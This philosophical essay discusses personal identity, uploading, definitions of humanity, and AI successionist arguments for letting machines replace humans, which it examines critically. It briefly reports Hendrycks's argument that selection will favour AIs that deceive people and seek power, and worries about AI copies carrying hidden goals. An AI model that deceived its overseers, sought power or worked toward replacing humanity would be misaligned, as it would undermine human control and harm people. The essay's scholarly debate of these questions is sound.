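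An optimist can answer that these limits matter to us because of our present psychology, which could be changed. *Nick Bostrom's new book Deep Utopia is out today* describes a plastic utopia in which human nature would be "entirely malleable", so immortals who got bored could adjust their brains to stop feeling bored.

Redesigning minds is a better answer to Williams than to Nussbaum. Boredom is a feature of minds, so a redesign can remove it. But courage requires something to be at risk, and no change in psychology can give an invulnerable being a life to risk. The optimist could reply that immortals can still risk a friendship or a life's work, or that we value courage mainly because the world is dangerous and could do without it in a safe one. These replies are reasonable, but an optimist who makes them concedes Nussbaum's point that some excellences would disappear, and claims only that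 others would make up for them.

Even in reply to Williams, much depends on how the optimist would eliminate boredom. Engineers could alter the grass-counting mathematician's brain so that every blade fascinated her as much as the last, or so that she kept finding new and deeper problems in mathematics. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life, and the first change removes only the feeling. A hedonist has no reason to prefer the second change if both are equally pleasant. A perfectionist does prefer it, but has trouble explaining why if people can make human nature whatever they want. If the engineers could make grass-counting part of her nature, then by Hurka's standard she might be perfecting herself by counting grass.

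Self-direction gives another way to tell such changes apart, by asking who made them and why. If she understood both treatments, thought about them for a long time and chose the grass, she exercised a good deal of control over her life, even if the result is strange. If machines altered her because contented people are easier to look after, she has lost that control, though she won't mind because the change also made her happy.

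## Who counts as "us"

A mathematician who let engineers make her fascinated by grass would presumably still be the same person. If they kept altering her for centuries, or moved her mind onto a computer, it would be much less clear that she still existed. The same problem arises for humanity as a whole. People who fear that humanity will not survive superintelligence seldom say what would have to exist in a thousand years for it to have survived.

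Sauchelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that who counts as "us" depends on what we are. Writers on existential risk rarely explain in detail whom they mean by "humanity" and "us". If some machines could be some of us, a future with only machines would not necessarily be one in which we had died out.

### Organisms or minds

According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. Some animalists think the organism must be alive, so a person stops existing at death, while others think a corpse is the same person in a dead phase. An organism can survive the replacement of all its matter over time, which human organisms undergo, as long as its internal organisation stays continuous enough.

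According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. If machines keep a patient's body alive but the patient will never again remember or feel anything, animalists think the patient is still there, while psychological theorists think only the body is. The two sides may also disagree about brain transplants. If surgeons put your brain into another body and your mind went with it, many people would say you had changed bodies.

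Sauchelli points out that rejecting animalism doesn't require believing in an immaterial soul. A mind can depend entirely on a nervous system and still end before the body does, or outlast most of it. Scientists often take animalism for granted, perhaps because they think a soul is the only alternative.

Animalism and psychological theories of personal identity are about individuals, but humanity can outlive all its current members. On either theory, nobody alive today is the same person as any baby born in 2150, yet we wouldn't call one generation replacing another our extinction. Humanity survives only if it gains new members of the right kind. For an animalist, that kind is the human organism. A psychological theorist has to specify which sort of mind is ours, since parrots probably have minds too. Sauchelli mentions consciousness, memory, intentions, plans and character as candidates.

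### A property called H

Anyone who defines existential risk by what happens to "us" needs to define "us" broadly enough to include our descendants and narrowly enough to exclude dangerous machines. Few people would say we had gone extinct if environmental damage led our descendants to evolve into a new species that still enjoyed our books, spoke some of our languages and improved on our technology.

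Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, which a being has if it is either *Homo sapiens* or another kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. This relation includes ancestry and may include carrying on our culture. An existential risk would then be a risk to the beings that have H.

Transhumanists can't accept this definition if they also hope to upload themselves:

1. Transhumanists of this kind believe that people could survive as uploads.
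2. An upload is not a biological organism, so it doesn't have H.
3. So everyone could lose H and still survive.
4. So a future without H need not be a future without us.

They have to give up either the hope or the definition. Some psychological theorists have an easier time. They think the laws of nature allow minds like ours only in living nervous systems, so they could amend H to cover every being with the right sort of nervous system. The amended property, H*, would apply to the right beings, though only because minds happen to need such nervous systems.

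Animalists can adopt H by saying that we are living organisms of *Homo sapiens* or a suitably related species. Sauchelli calls this "H-animalism" and isn't sure that such an open-ended, either-or property can make us what we are. The view also has trouble with a case in which the environment gets so bad that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They keep their memories and friends, and may later return to bodies like ours. An H-animalist has to say that the replacement made humanity extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree. If so, they should adopt the psychological approach and stop saying that AI threatens us as members of *Homo sapiens*.

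The psychological approach also implies, strangely, that if our survival depends on continuous memory, anything that broke this continuity for everyone would be an existential disaster. Suppose a virus erased all personal memories overnight and did no other damage. Billions of healthy people would wake up able to learn, love and raise children, but on this theory none of them would be one of us. An animalist would call it a terrible epidemic of amnesia, which seems closer to the truth, at least for humanity as a whole.

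### When a machine could be one of us

Animalists and H-animalists hold that a machine that isn't a biological organism can never be one of us, so if such machines take over and humans die out, we are extinct. Psychological theorists who think minds need living tissue would count a machine as one of us only if it contained the right tissue and was conscious. People in the debate usually have other kinds of machines in mind.

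Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. If they are right, a digital machine could have everything crucial to us, and Sauchelli says it might count as one of us, perhaps as an exceptionally gifted relative. He imagines machines that try to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental catastrophe and fail. A functionalist could regard the world the machines inherit as better for humanity than one in which nobody was left. If the machines had killed everyone instead, that would be a catastrophe for the people they killed, even if the machines counted as "us" afterwards.

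Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he isn't convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in digital form. He adds that machines outside humanity might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

To count as one of us, a being must have some link to us, such as descent or inheritance, and not just the right sort of mind. If humans died out while thoughtful, affectionate aliens flourished in a distant galaxy, nobody would conclude that we had survived. Machines that people built, and that learned from human writing, would have such a link. Whether it is close enough seems more a matter for us to decide than to discover, because people could know every fact about where the machines came from and still disagree.

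### Three definitions of humanity

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. MichaelA's *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020) points out that the definition therefore covers humanity's "descendants" as well as *Homo sapiens*. Ord's reason is that humans are the only beings that we know of who can respond to moral arguments and decide to do what is best. Nothing would push the world towards justice if that ability disappeared, but other beings could preserve that ability.

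Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what makes the loss of humanity so bad from an impartial point of view, one that shows no special concern for humans. Her answer is that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. From this point of view, evolving into a new species would not in itself be a cause for concern, and replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient. Her best definition of existential catastrophe in terms of extinction refers to the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable, and "Earth-originating" so that the survival of distant aliens doesn't count. She then argues that extinction is too narrow a test, since a permanent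 world dictatorship could be about as bad.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, thinks Ord and Bostrom are no longer talking about humans. She tests the dictionary definition of humanity, all living human beings, against three cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single man and woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so there is no more science, art or complex language. In the third, everybody lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. Human beings still exist in all three cases, but she thinks most people would say that humanity was over. She concludes that humanity must involve more than the existence of the species.

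Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She includes bodies because uploads or conscious machines could also reason, make discoveries and flourish, so if humanity consisted only of human achievements, abilities and flourishing, it could continue without any humans. On her definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She concludes that the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction.

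Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter. She answers with a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it may make no difference who writes the symphonies, but it matters *to us* that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects that this feeling isn't enough to guide policy, and that we need a good reason why kinship should matter to us. His demand seems fair, since Finneron-Burns also wants her definition to direct efforts at preventing extinction. But it doesn't show that no such reason exists, and defenders of loyalty to one's own kind have tried to supply one.

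The other half of her definition, that humanity requires flourishing, causes more trouble. It implies that humanity has already ended in the totalitarian case, although billions of people are alive. If they overthrew the government a century later and started to live well, it would be odd to say that humanity had come back from extinction. The natural description is that humanity survived in a dreadful state, and that people had less reason to be glad it survived.

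### People as patterns

Whether *we* survive transformation also depends on whether uploading moves a person or makes a copy. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a gradual method in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), an early defence of uploading. A robot surgeon opens your skull while you are awake and writes a program that imitates a clump of about 100 neurons. You press a button that switches between the neurons and the program, and if you notice no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons. The surgeon repeats this until your whole mind runs on a computer.

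Moravec contrasts two ideas of what a person is. According to "body identity", a person is the stuff of their body and dies if that is lost. According to "pattern identity", which he accepts, a person is the pattern and process in their head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compares a person to a sentence. A thousand printed copies of a sentence contain only one message, which survives until the last copy is gone. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues for a similar view on the grounds that our bodies constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, so what lasts is more like the shape that water takes as it rushes past rocks. But in a passage that Nautilus reproduces, he wonders whether he would be the original, the copy or both if someone copied his pattern.

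Moravec argues that two fresh copies of a person are one person and become two as their experiences diverge. In his view, destroying one immediately loses nothing, but destroying it after a year is murder. Yet people change a great deal in a year without being copied. If divergence makes the copies different people, it isn't obvious why the same amount of change doesn't make you a different person from who you were a year ago. Moravec comes close to accepting this when he says that an old backup contains "a slightly different person".

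In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson asks what sort of thing a pattern is. Every English copy of *Moby-Dick* has the same pattern of words, so a pattern seems to be something many objects can share, like a colour. That would explain how one person could be in two computers at once. But your body has countless patterns, including the present position of your limbs, and the theory that we are patterns has to explain why exactly one of them thinks. If thinking consists in having a certain pattern, then the thinker is the thing that has the pattern, which is your body, and nobody can upload a body.

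Patterns also can't change. If you rearrange a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change, but squareness doesn't become round. People do change, for example when they fall asleep, so a person can't be a pattern. A person might be a particular *instance* of a pattern, but so is every stone and shoe, and that gives no reason to think a person could move to a computer. Processes do change, so Moravec could rely on his word "process" instead, but a process in a brain and a similar one in a computer can run at the same time, which makes them two processes.

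Olson thinks we are material things, and that a material thing can replace its parts gradually but not all at once. You can't send a dog by telegraph, however much information you transmit, because the dog stays behind. He thinks an organism or a brain likewise stays behind when someone uploads its information. He allows that Moravec's gradual method avoids some of the difficulties, but doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading while rejecting the instant kind. Other philosophers have since defended that position, arguing that in gradual replacement each state of the person is still the main cause of the next.

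### The copying case

Suppose a hospital scans Ruth's brain without harming her and uses the scan to create a conscious duplicate on a computer. The duplicate and the woman who gets up from the table both remember Ruth's childhood and believe they are Ruth. If both were the person who lay down to be scanned, they would be the same person, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. But they aren't the same person, since the woman can leave the hospital while the duplicate stays on the computer. So at most one of them is Ruth, and nearly everyone would say it is the woman.

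On Thursday the woman dies in a car crash. Nothing happens to the duplicate that day. If the duplicate wasn't Ruth on Wednesday, a crash across town can't have turned it into her, so Ruth is dead.

If the scan had destroyed her brain, as in the usual stories about uploading, the computer would have received the same information in the same way. The only difference would be that nobody got up from the table, and it is hard to see how that could make the duplicate into Ruth.

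A defender of uploading can say that psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a mind over time, preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Ruth would then survive the destructive scan, which produces one successor, but the harmless scan would kill her because it produces two, and the woman left in her body would be a new person with her memories. Olson observes that if this were right, Martians could end his life by secretly scanning his brain, and nobody would notice. The defender could add that when there are two successors, the one with the original body is Ruth. That gives the right answer, but Olson sees no reason why the body should matter only when there are two successors.

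He also imagines two societies with the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his philosophy, and would rather not put the real man through it. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back to attract tourists. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, so if uploading transfers a person, there is no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and manufacturing a copy.

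### Parfit's answer

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry about the wrong thing in such cases. In his view, no soul or other extra fact settles whether a future person is you. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) explains this by comparing people to nations. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity we require, and someone who knew everything about the people, the laws and the culture would have nothing further to find out.

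Suppose the hospital destroys Ruth's brain and runs the scan on two computers. Neither duplicate has a better claim than the other to be Ruth, and they can't both be her, so neither is. On Parfit's theory, she would have survived if the hospital had used only one computer. Yet the first duplicate is the same whether or not the second exists. If one upload is as good as ordinary survival, a second can't make the result as bad as death. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that identity is not what matters. Ruth has reason to want somebody to be psychologically continuous with her, whether or not that person is her.

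In the original case, Ruth does die on Thursday, but on Parfit's view this is much less bad than it sounds. Someone will still have her character, plans and memories up to Monday, and the loss is roughly three days. Parfit's view is only partly good news for people who fear death, because, as Weir reports it, continuity deserves only modest concern compared with what we usually feel about our own survival, and less as it weakens.

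Olson tests Parfit's view that continuity, not identity, is what matters. He imagines kidnappers who will scan his brain harmlessly, create a duplicate, and torture either the duplicate or the man with his body, whichever he chooses. On Parfit's view he ought to be indifferent, but even if he were completely selfish he would much rather they tortured the duplicate. Most of us would probably choose the same way. Parfit's defenders can answer that our reactions to copies may be unreliable because we have always lived one to a body, and Olson admits that he isn't very confident in his. The case shows how strongly we feel that identity matters, but Parfit never denied that we feel this way.

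Others accept Parfit's account of what identity is but not his conclusion. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about six-sided solids with square faces. When he learns that they are the same thing, he should start valuing the solids, not stop valuing cubes. Likewise, Sosa argues, we should value non-branching continuity once we learn that our survival consists in it. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less when she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Weir's comparison seems closer, because Parfit's theory takes away something that most of us thought survival involved.

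Weir uses this against transhumanists who want to upload to escape death. They assume that their own survival matters a great deal, which Parfit thinks makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact. But they also think uploading would let them survive because they take identity to be just continuity, and they can't easily hold both views. The dilemma doesn't apply to people who would upload for another reason, such as preserving human memories and culture.

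### Transformation and the two replacements

The views about humanity treat the three futures as follows:

| View | Transformation | Conscious replacement | Unconscious replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | We end when the last human organism does | We end | We end |
| H-animalism | We survive enhancement but not uploading | We end | We end |
| Psychological approach, if minds need living tissue | We survive while we keep that tissue | We survive only if the machines contain it and have minds like ours | We end |
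| Psychological approach, if computers can have minds | We survive, even as uploads | We may survive, if the machines' minds are enough like ours | We end |
| Ord | Humanity survives if the results are moral agents | Humanity survives if the machines are moral agents | Depends on whether something that feels nothing can be a moral agent |
| Greaves | Not in itself a catastrophe | Need not be a catastrophe | A catastrophe, unless the machines create other beings who live well |
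| Finneron-Burns | Humanity ends when human bodies do | Humanity ends | Humanity ends |

Moravec and Parfit wrote about individuals, so unlike most of these views, theirs can distinguish people transforming themselves from conscious machines replacing them. People who upload themselves keep their memories and plans, whereas newly built machines have no earlier life to continue. On Moravec's view the people who upload survive, while on Parfit's they keep what matters, though less of it as they change. But a newborn baby has no earlier life to continue either, so the lack of continuity can't be what makes replacement by machines worse than replacement by our children.

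Uploading could also kill everyone without ending humanity. If Olson is right, a destructive scan kills the person scanned, so billions of people would die if every human being uploaded this way. Humanity would still survive in Ord's sense if the duplicates were conscious and responded to moral reasons. They would be our successors, as children are, though each would mistakenly remember having been one of us.

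Whether a future contains us is a different question from whether it is worth having. Hardly anyone would want the wretched world government, though it contains us. An animalist can say that replacement by conscious machines would end humanity and still think the machines would lead wonderful lives, while a functionalist can accept the same machines as members of humanity and fear that they will be cruel. Ord's wide definition makes it easy to confuse the two questions, because someone who hears that humanity will survive is likely to picture people. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, which is hostile to Bostrom's approach, Bostrom's former institute sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life from Earth, including machines, and "hx-risk" for threats to humans. Using both terms, people can agree about what a peaceful takeover by conscious machines would end and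 still disagree about how bad that would be.

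## Whether better successors would make up for the loss of humans

Some people would welcome a peaceful takeover by conscious machines, even if it meant the end of humanity, because they think the machines would be better than us and would make better use of the world. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and describes a symposium they held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organiser, market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". According to a Wired report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, this means an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

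Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label obscures a larger group who also want posthumans to take over, but as transformed versions of ourselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described both possibilities in a 2017 blog post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Humans can be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) People who merge with machines keep some continuity with their earlier selves, so successionists who expect separate machine heirs have more to justify.

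Spelled out, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to make machine minds that are better than human ones, or that live better lives.
2. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever sustains humans is not available to the machines.
3. It is better for the better minds or lives to have those resources.
4. People can hand over without suffering much themselves.
5. So people ought to hand over.

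The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which defenders support in different ways. Some appeal to the direction of evolution, others to the idea that the machines are our descendants. Still others say that value counts the same whoever has it, and that the machines would have more of it.

### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, is probably the best-known scientist to defend succession. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for it instead of resisting it, and he has repeated the message since. The abstract of his *The future of AI* describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which we should meet with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*,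 he also thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggests that we might regard them as citizens in some contexts.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that machines or machine-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how to run the world, and that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

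The step about governments is weaker than it seems, because countries can agree to stop one activity without sharing a view of the world. Countries that disagreed about almost everything else still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Rubin recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines because they fear being overtaken. Stopping AI would be much harder than phasing out a few chemicals, but that doesn't make AI inevitable.

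Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, even if it is inevitable. But he encourages people to feel positive about it, partly because understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, and partly because of what succession would mean for the universe. He divides cosmic history into four stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed beings. Plants and animals, including humans, can reproduce without understanding how they work, but he argues that designers understand what they make and can therefore change it on purpose.

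Patel agreed with all four steps of the prediction but wouldn't say that he welcomed the result. He said that someone living in Russia in the 1900s might have wanted change but would have been wise to ask what kind. Sutton replied that he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad, that most people have little influence on it anyway, and that nobody is entitled to control the future just for having been here first. These are reasons to be open to change in general, but not to prefer machines to, say, better governments.

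### What selection rewards

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, put the evolutionary reason simply at a party in 2015, when he called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and says the movement has no particular allegiance to biology.

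Selection favours whatever leaves more copies. It has produced some very intelligent animals, but it doesn't aim at intelligence or at anything else. Suppose two kinds of machine start out in equal numbers. The workers spend all their income on copying themselves and leave two copies each in every round. The musicians are identical except that they spend a tenth of their income on playing music, so they leave 1.8 copies on average. After 50 rounds, workers outnumber musicians by (2/1.8)^50, or about 194 to 1. If there is room for only a limited number of machines, the musicians will eventually disappear. This happens because music costs money and doesn't help with making copies, not because music is worthless or the workers are cleverer.

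Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores futures of this kind. If digital minds compete freely, those that devote any resources to enjoyment may lose to those that don't, and consciousness itself may disappear if minds can work more efficiently without it. The outcome could be unconscious replacement, with a highly complex economy and nobody in it to benefit. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection already acts on AI, because companies and armies keep and copy the systems that help them compete. He expects this pressure to favour systems that deceive people and gain power when doing so is advantageous.

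Selection sometimes favors what we value. It gave us affection for our children and pleasure in company, presumably because these helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But future competition may not reward the same things. A successionist who trusts evolution needs a standard other than survival to say which of its products are improvements, since every surviving species meets that one.

Sutton could answer that design will replace blind copying, but he also wants decentralised development and expects AIs to design other AIs. If many designers compete, the designs that attract the most resources will spread, whatever their designers intended. Sutton himself foresees a related danger: if an AI sends out copies to learn new things and then merges with them, the copies could bring back viruses or hidden goals that take over the original.

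### Machines as descendants

Moravec called future machines our "mind children". In a passage that Rubin quotes from *Mind Children* (1988), he writes that our "artificial progeny" will usurp the human race, but he doesn't regard this as oblivion. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, so perhaps we should be glad too. One researcher at the New York symposium said he could accept human extinction because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it.

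The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems are literally our descendants. Darwinian theory, he says, applies to anything that tends to cause future things like itself, with a similar tendency, and DNA is only one way of doing this. People have long passed on behaviour through culture, and AI systems now inherit as much of our culture as they can absorb. Since evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, Hanson thinks we should see these systems as heirs rather than rivals.

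Hanson applies his definition of descendants consistently, and the results show that it implies little about what we should value. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants, as are the novels that your novel inspired and the copies of a computer virus you wrote. Hanson says that pebbles aren't very valuable descendants because they share few features with us and soon stop. A virus that could rewrite itself and spread forever would do better by that test, but nobody would want to leave the world to it. One objection printed with the essay is that people seldom care about descendants simply as descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans share.

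Examples from family life support this objection. A couple who adopt a baby at birth love her as their daughter, although neither is her ancestor. A man who learns he has a grown-up son on another continent may be curious about him, but they will have to get to know each other before they are close. The kind of kinship that makes us glad of someone's success seems to come largely from a shared life and values, and descent is one common way of acquiring these.

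Training on human writing might count as a sort of upbringing. Patel suggested that developers should treat AI as parents treat a child, making sure it grows up honest and refuses to do harm, but not planning its whole life. This is a sensible aim, but it shows that descent from humans isn't enough to make a successor acceptable. Patel pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human too. If we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would be alarmed to hand over to them, however closely they were related to us.

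The comparison with children fails in another way. Parents leave the world to their children because they grow old and die, and they would do so even if the children were less able. A family with a gifted foster child wouldn't disinherit its other children. In conscious replacement, machines take the place human grandchildren would have had. Hanson himself says that the descendants most worth indulging are those who do least harm to our other descendants, and machines that displace all the others do badly by that measure.

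Descent gives a reason to want machine offspring as well as human ones. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial beings could live such lives. A mathematician who leaves a problem unsolved might be comforted to think that others, human or not, will keep working on it, but someone who spent her life keeping a village's dialect alive would probably want human speakers. If humanity were dying out anyway, machine heirs could be much better than nothing. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts this but rejects choosing machines when we could have human descendants.

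### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

In the most careful defence of succession, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argues that we should replace our species because artificial creatures could live much better lives. His argument doesn't depend on evolution or descent. He takes a low view of evolution, which he says shaped our bodies for survival rather than well-being and left us with joint pain, desires that nothing can satisfy, and prejudice against outsiders.

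Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to love, and that these minds can lack our vices. He then asks what we owe to the future. Suppose we could enrich ourselves now by letting the climate become far worse for people in 2200. The policy would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be alive in 2200 than if we hadn't adopted it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, since they wouldn't have existed without it. Most of us still think the policy would be wrong. The reason must be that future lives would go worse, whoever lived them.

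He argues that if we have that reason not to make future lives worse, we have the same sort of reason to make them better. Under what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make future lives go much better, even if different beings will exist as a result. He also defends the principle by arguing that almost any large policy does both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harms counted, hardly any such policy would be permissible.

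Artificial creatures would live better than humans and use fewer resources, so the principle favours them. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humans would dwindle over generations, as in the replacement futures discussed here, and the last of them would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that this would be the "good and decent thing" to do, not that we have a strict duty to do it.

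He considers the objection that imperfection makes a life better, because overcoming obstacles is part of what makes it worthwhile. He answers that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right number of obstacles, and that if dying or failing in love adds something to a life, designers can build artificial creatures that do the same. He also doubts that we could perfect human beings instead, because our bodies are hard to repair and need a lot of farmland. He replies to those who value humans for the sake of diversity that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities would preserve whatever value lies in the species.

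That last concession, allowing small human communities, changes the proposal considerably because humans would not be extinct. It also raises the question of why the communities have to be small. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* would happily replace many forests with improved ones where bears and wolves never attacked people, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value. Someone could apply the same reasoning to replacing humans with machines.

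The principle also applies only if the cost to us is comparatively low, and Shiller measures that cost mainly by the comfort of the last generations. Many people want grandchildren, and want their religion or their city to last. Replacing humanity would frustrate these wishes even if the last generations lived in luxury. Shiller would call attachment to our own kind a bias we should set aside, but his principle as stated is about costs, and disappointing nearly everyone on Earth is a cost whether or not their wishes are biased. The benefits could still be larger, but judging that requires a way to add them up.

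### Counting minds

Suppose Earth can support either 10 billion humans or 100 billion machines. Each human life has a welfare of 70, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. If the machines are conscious, each of their lives has a welfare of 90. If they aren't, they have no welfare, and nothing in a world of machines is good or bad for anyone. Let p be the probability that they are conscious.

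| View | Humans stay | Machines take over | Replacement is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 billion × 70 = 700 billion | 100 billion × 90 × p = 9,000 billion × p | p is above about 8 per cent |
| Average welfare, with a mindless world counted as 0 | 70 | 90 × p | p is above about 78 per cent |
| Welfare of people who already exist | Whatever it is for them | The same, minus what the change costs them | They would themselves gain from it, whatever p is |

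Few people know how likely it is that AI successors would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so AI on its present course is unlikely to have it, though systems more like brains or living things might. Part of his case is that living things continually rebuild themselves, a process called autopoiesis. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) that he doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, and that an AI system could have a minimal form of it. Suppose two people side with Seth and put the probability that the successors would be conscious at 10 per cent. If one judges outcomes by total welfare and the other by average welfare, the first should favour replacement and the second should oppose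 it, even though they agree on the probability.

Each view has implications that are hard to accept. At 10 per cent, the total view implies that we should give up a world of 10 billion good lives for one that will probably contain nobody. If the planet could support a trillion machines instead of 100 billion, the threshold would fall below 1 per cent. The average view avoids this but implies that a single machine with a welfare of 91 would make a better world than 100 billion machines with 90. The view that counts only existing people gives no weight to the new minds or to unborn humans, so it can't explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people in 2200.

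People who judge outcomes by total welfare have good reasons to be less keen on replacement than the first threshold suggests. The example assumes that conscious machines would have good lives. Suppose p is 20 per cent, but conscious machines are as likely to have a welfare of −50 as of 90. Their expected welfare is then 20, so the expected total is 100 billion × 0.2 × 20 = 400 billion, which is less than the humans' 700 billion.

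It may also be possible to wait. Let p be 10 per cent again, and suppose the machines would have good lives if they were conscious. Replacing humans at once has an expected total of 900 billion. Finding out first whether the machines are conscious, and handing over only if they are, has an expected total of 0.1 × 9,000 billion + 0.9 × 700 billion = 1,530 billion. Waiting has drawbacks, and Shiller grants that we may never be able to know whether a machine is conscious. But anyone who accepts the arithmetic in favour of replacement should accept this too, since humanity can't come back if the machines turn out to feel nothing.

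Keeping humans alongside the machines might be nearly as good as replacing them. In the example, 10 billion humans take up room that 100 billion machines could use. If machines spread beyond Earth and the available resources could support 10 trillion of them, keeping all the humans would reduce the number of machines by only 1 per cent. A strict believer in total welfare would still replace the humans to gain that 1 per cent, but someone with any doubt about the theory could give it up as a hedge against being wrong.

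Vox's Sigal Samuel rejects this whole approach. She thinks value is always value *to someone*, "and we're valuable to us". But conscious machines would be someone too, and their good lives would be good for them. Her point works against people who talk as if the universe itself gained from being more intelligent. It has much less force against Shiller, because he counts only what is good for somebody. To put humans first, she also needs to argue that we may give extra weight to our own kind.

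Faggella seems to care about more than totals. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks whether a better torch wouldn't be preferable. Handing the world to machines that feel nothing would put the flame out, so by his own view he has reason to be very cautious about p. But consciousness may not be enough. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were also distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity.

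### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that if a worthy successor has to meet many conditions, we are very unlikely to build one by luck. Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing just one could leave the future almost worthless, even if the machines kept all the others.

He gives three examples. A mind with nearly all our values but no capacity for boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings we value without caring whether they matched reality, so it would feel that it was helping a friend when it had no friends. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them.

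The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If the worth of a future is the average of the scores, a future with nine perfect parts and one missing is worth 0.9, and small mistakes are not very worrying. If the scores multiply, the same future is worth 0. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some parts behave more like scores that multiply. For example, it is hard to say what discoveries would be worth if nobody experienced anything. He doesn't claim that this is true of every part, and it might not be true of humour.

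He expects other minds to lack some of these parts because we got them by accident. Evolution made us dislike repetition in itself. A machine that simply maximised a goal would look for something new only as long as the search was likely to serve that goal. After trying a hundred dishes, it might order the best one for the next billion years. It would not come to see this as a mistake and change its goals, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had.

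Yudkowsky would accept a future that isn't full of humans. He says he would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he argues that such a galaxy won't come about by itself, because wanting a varied and surprising future is itself a human value. He thinks someone who gives up human values in order to be open-minded is likely to get something like a universe filled with paperclips.

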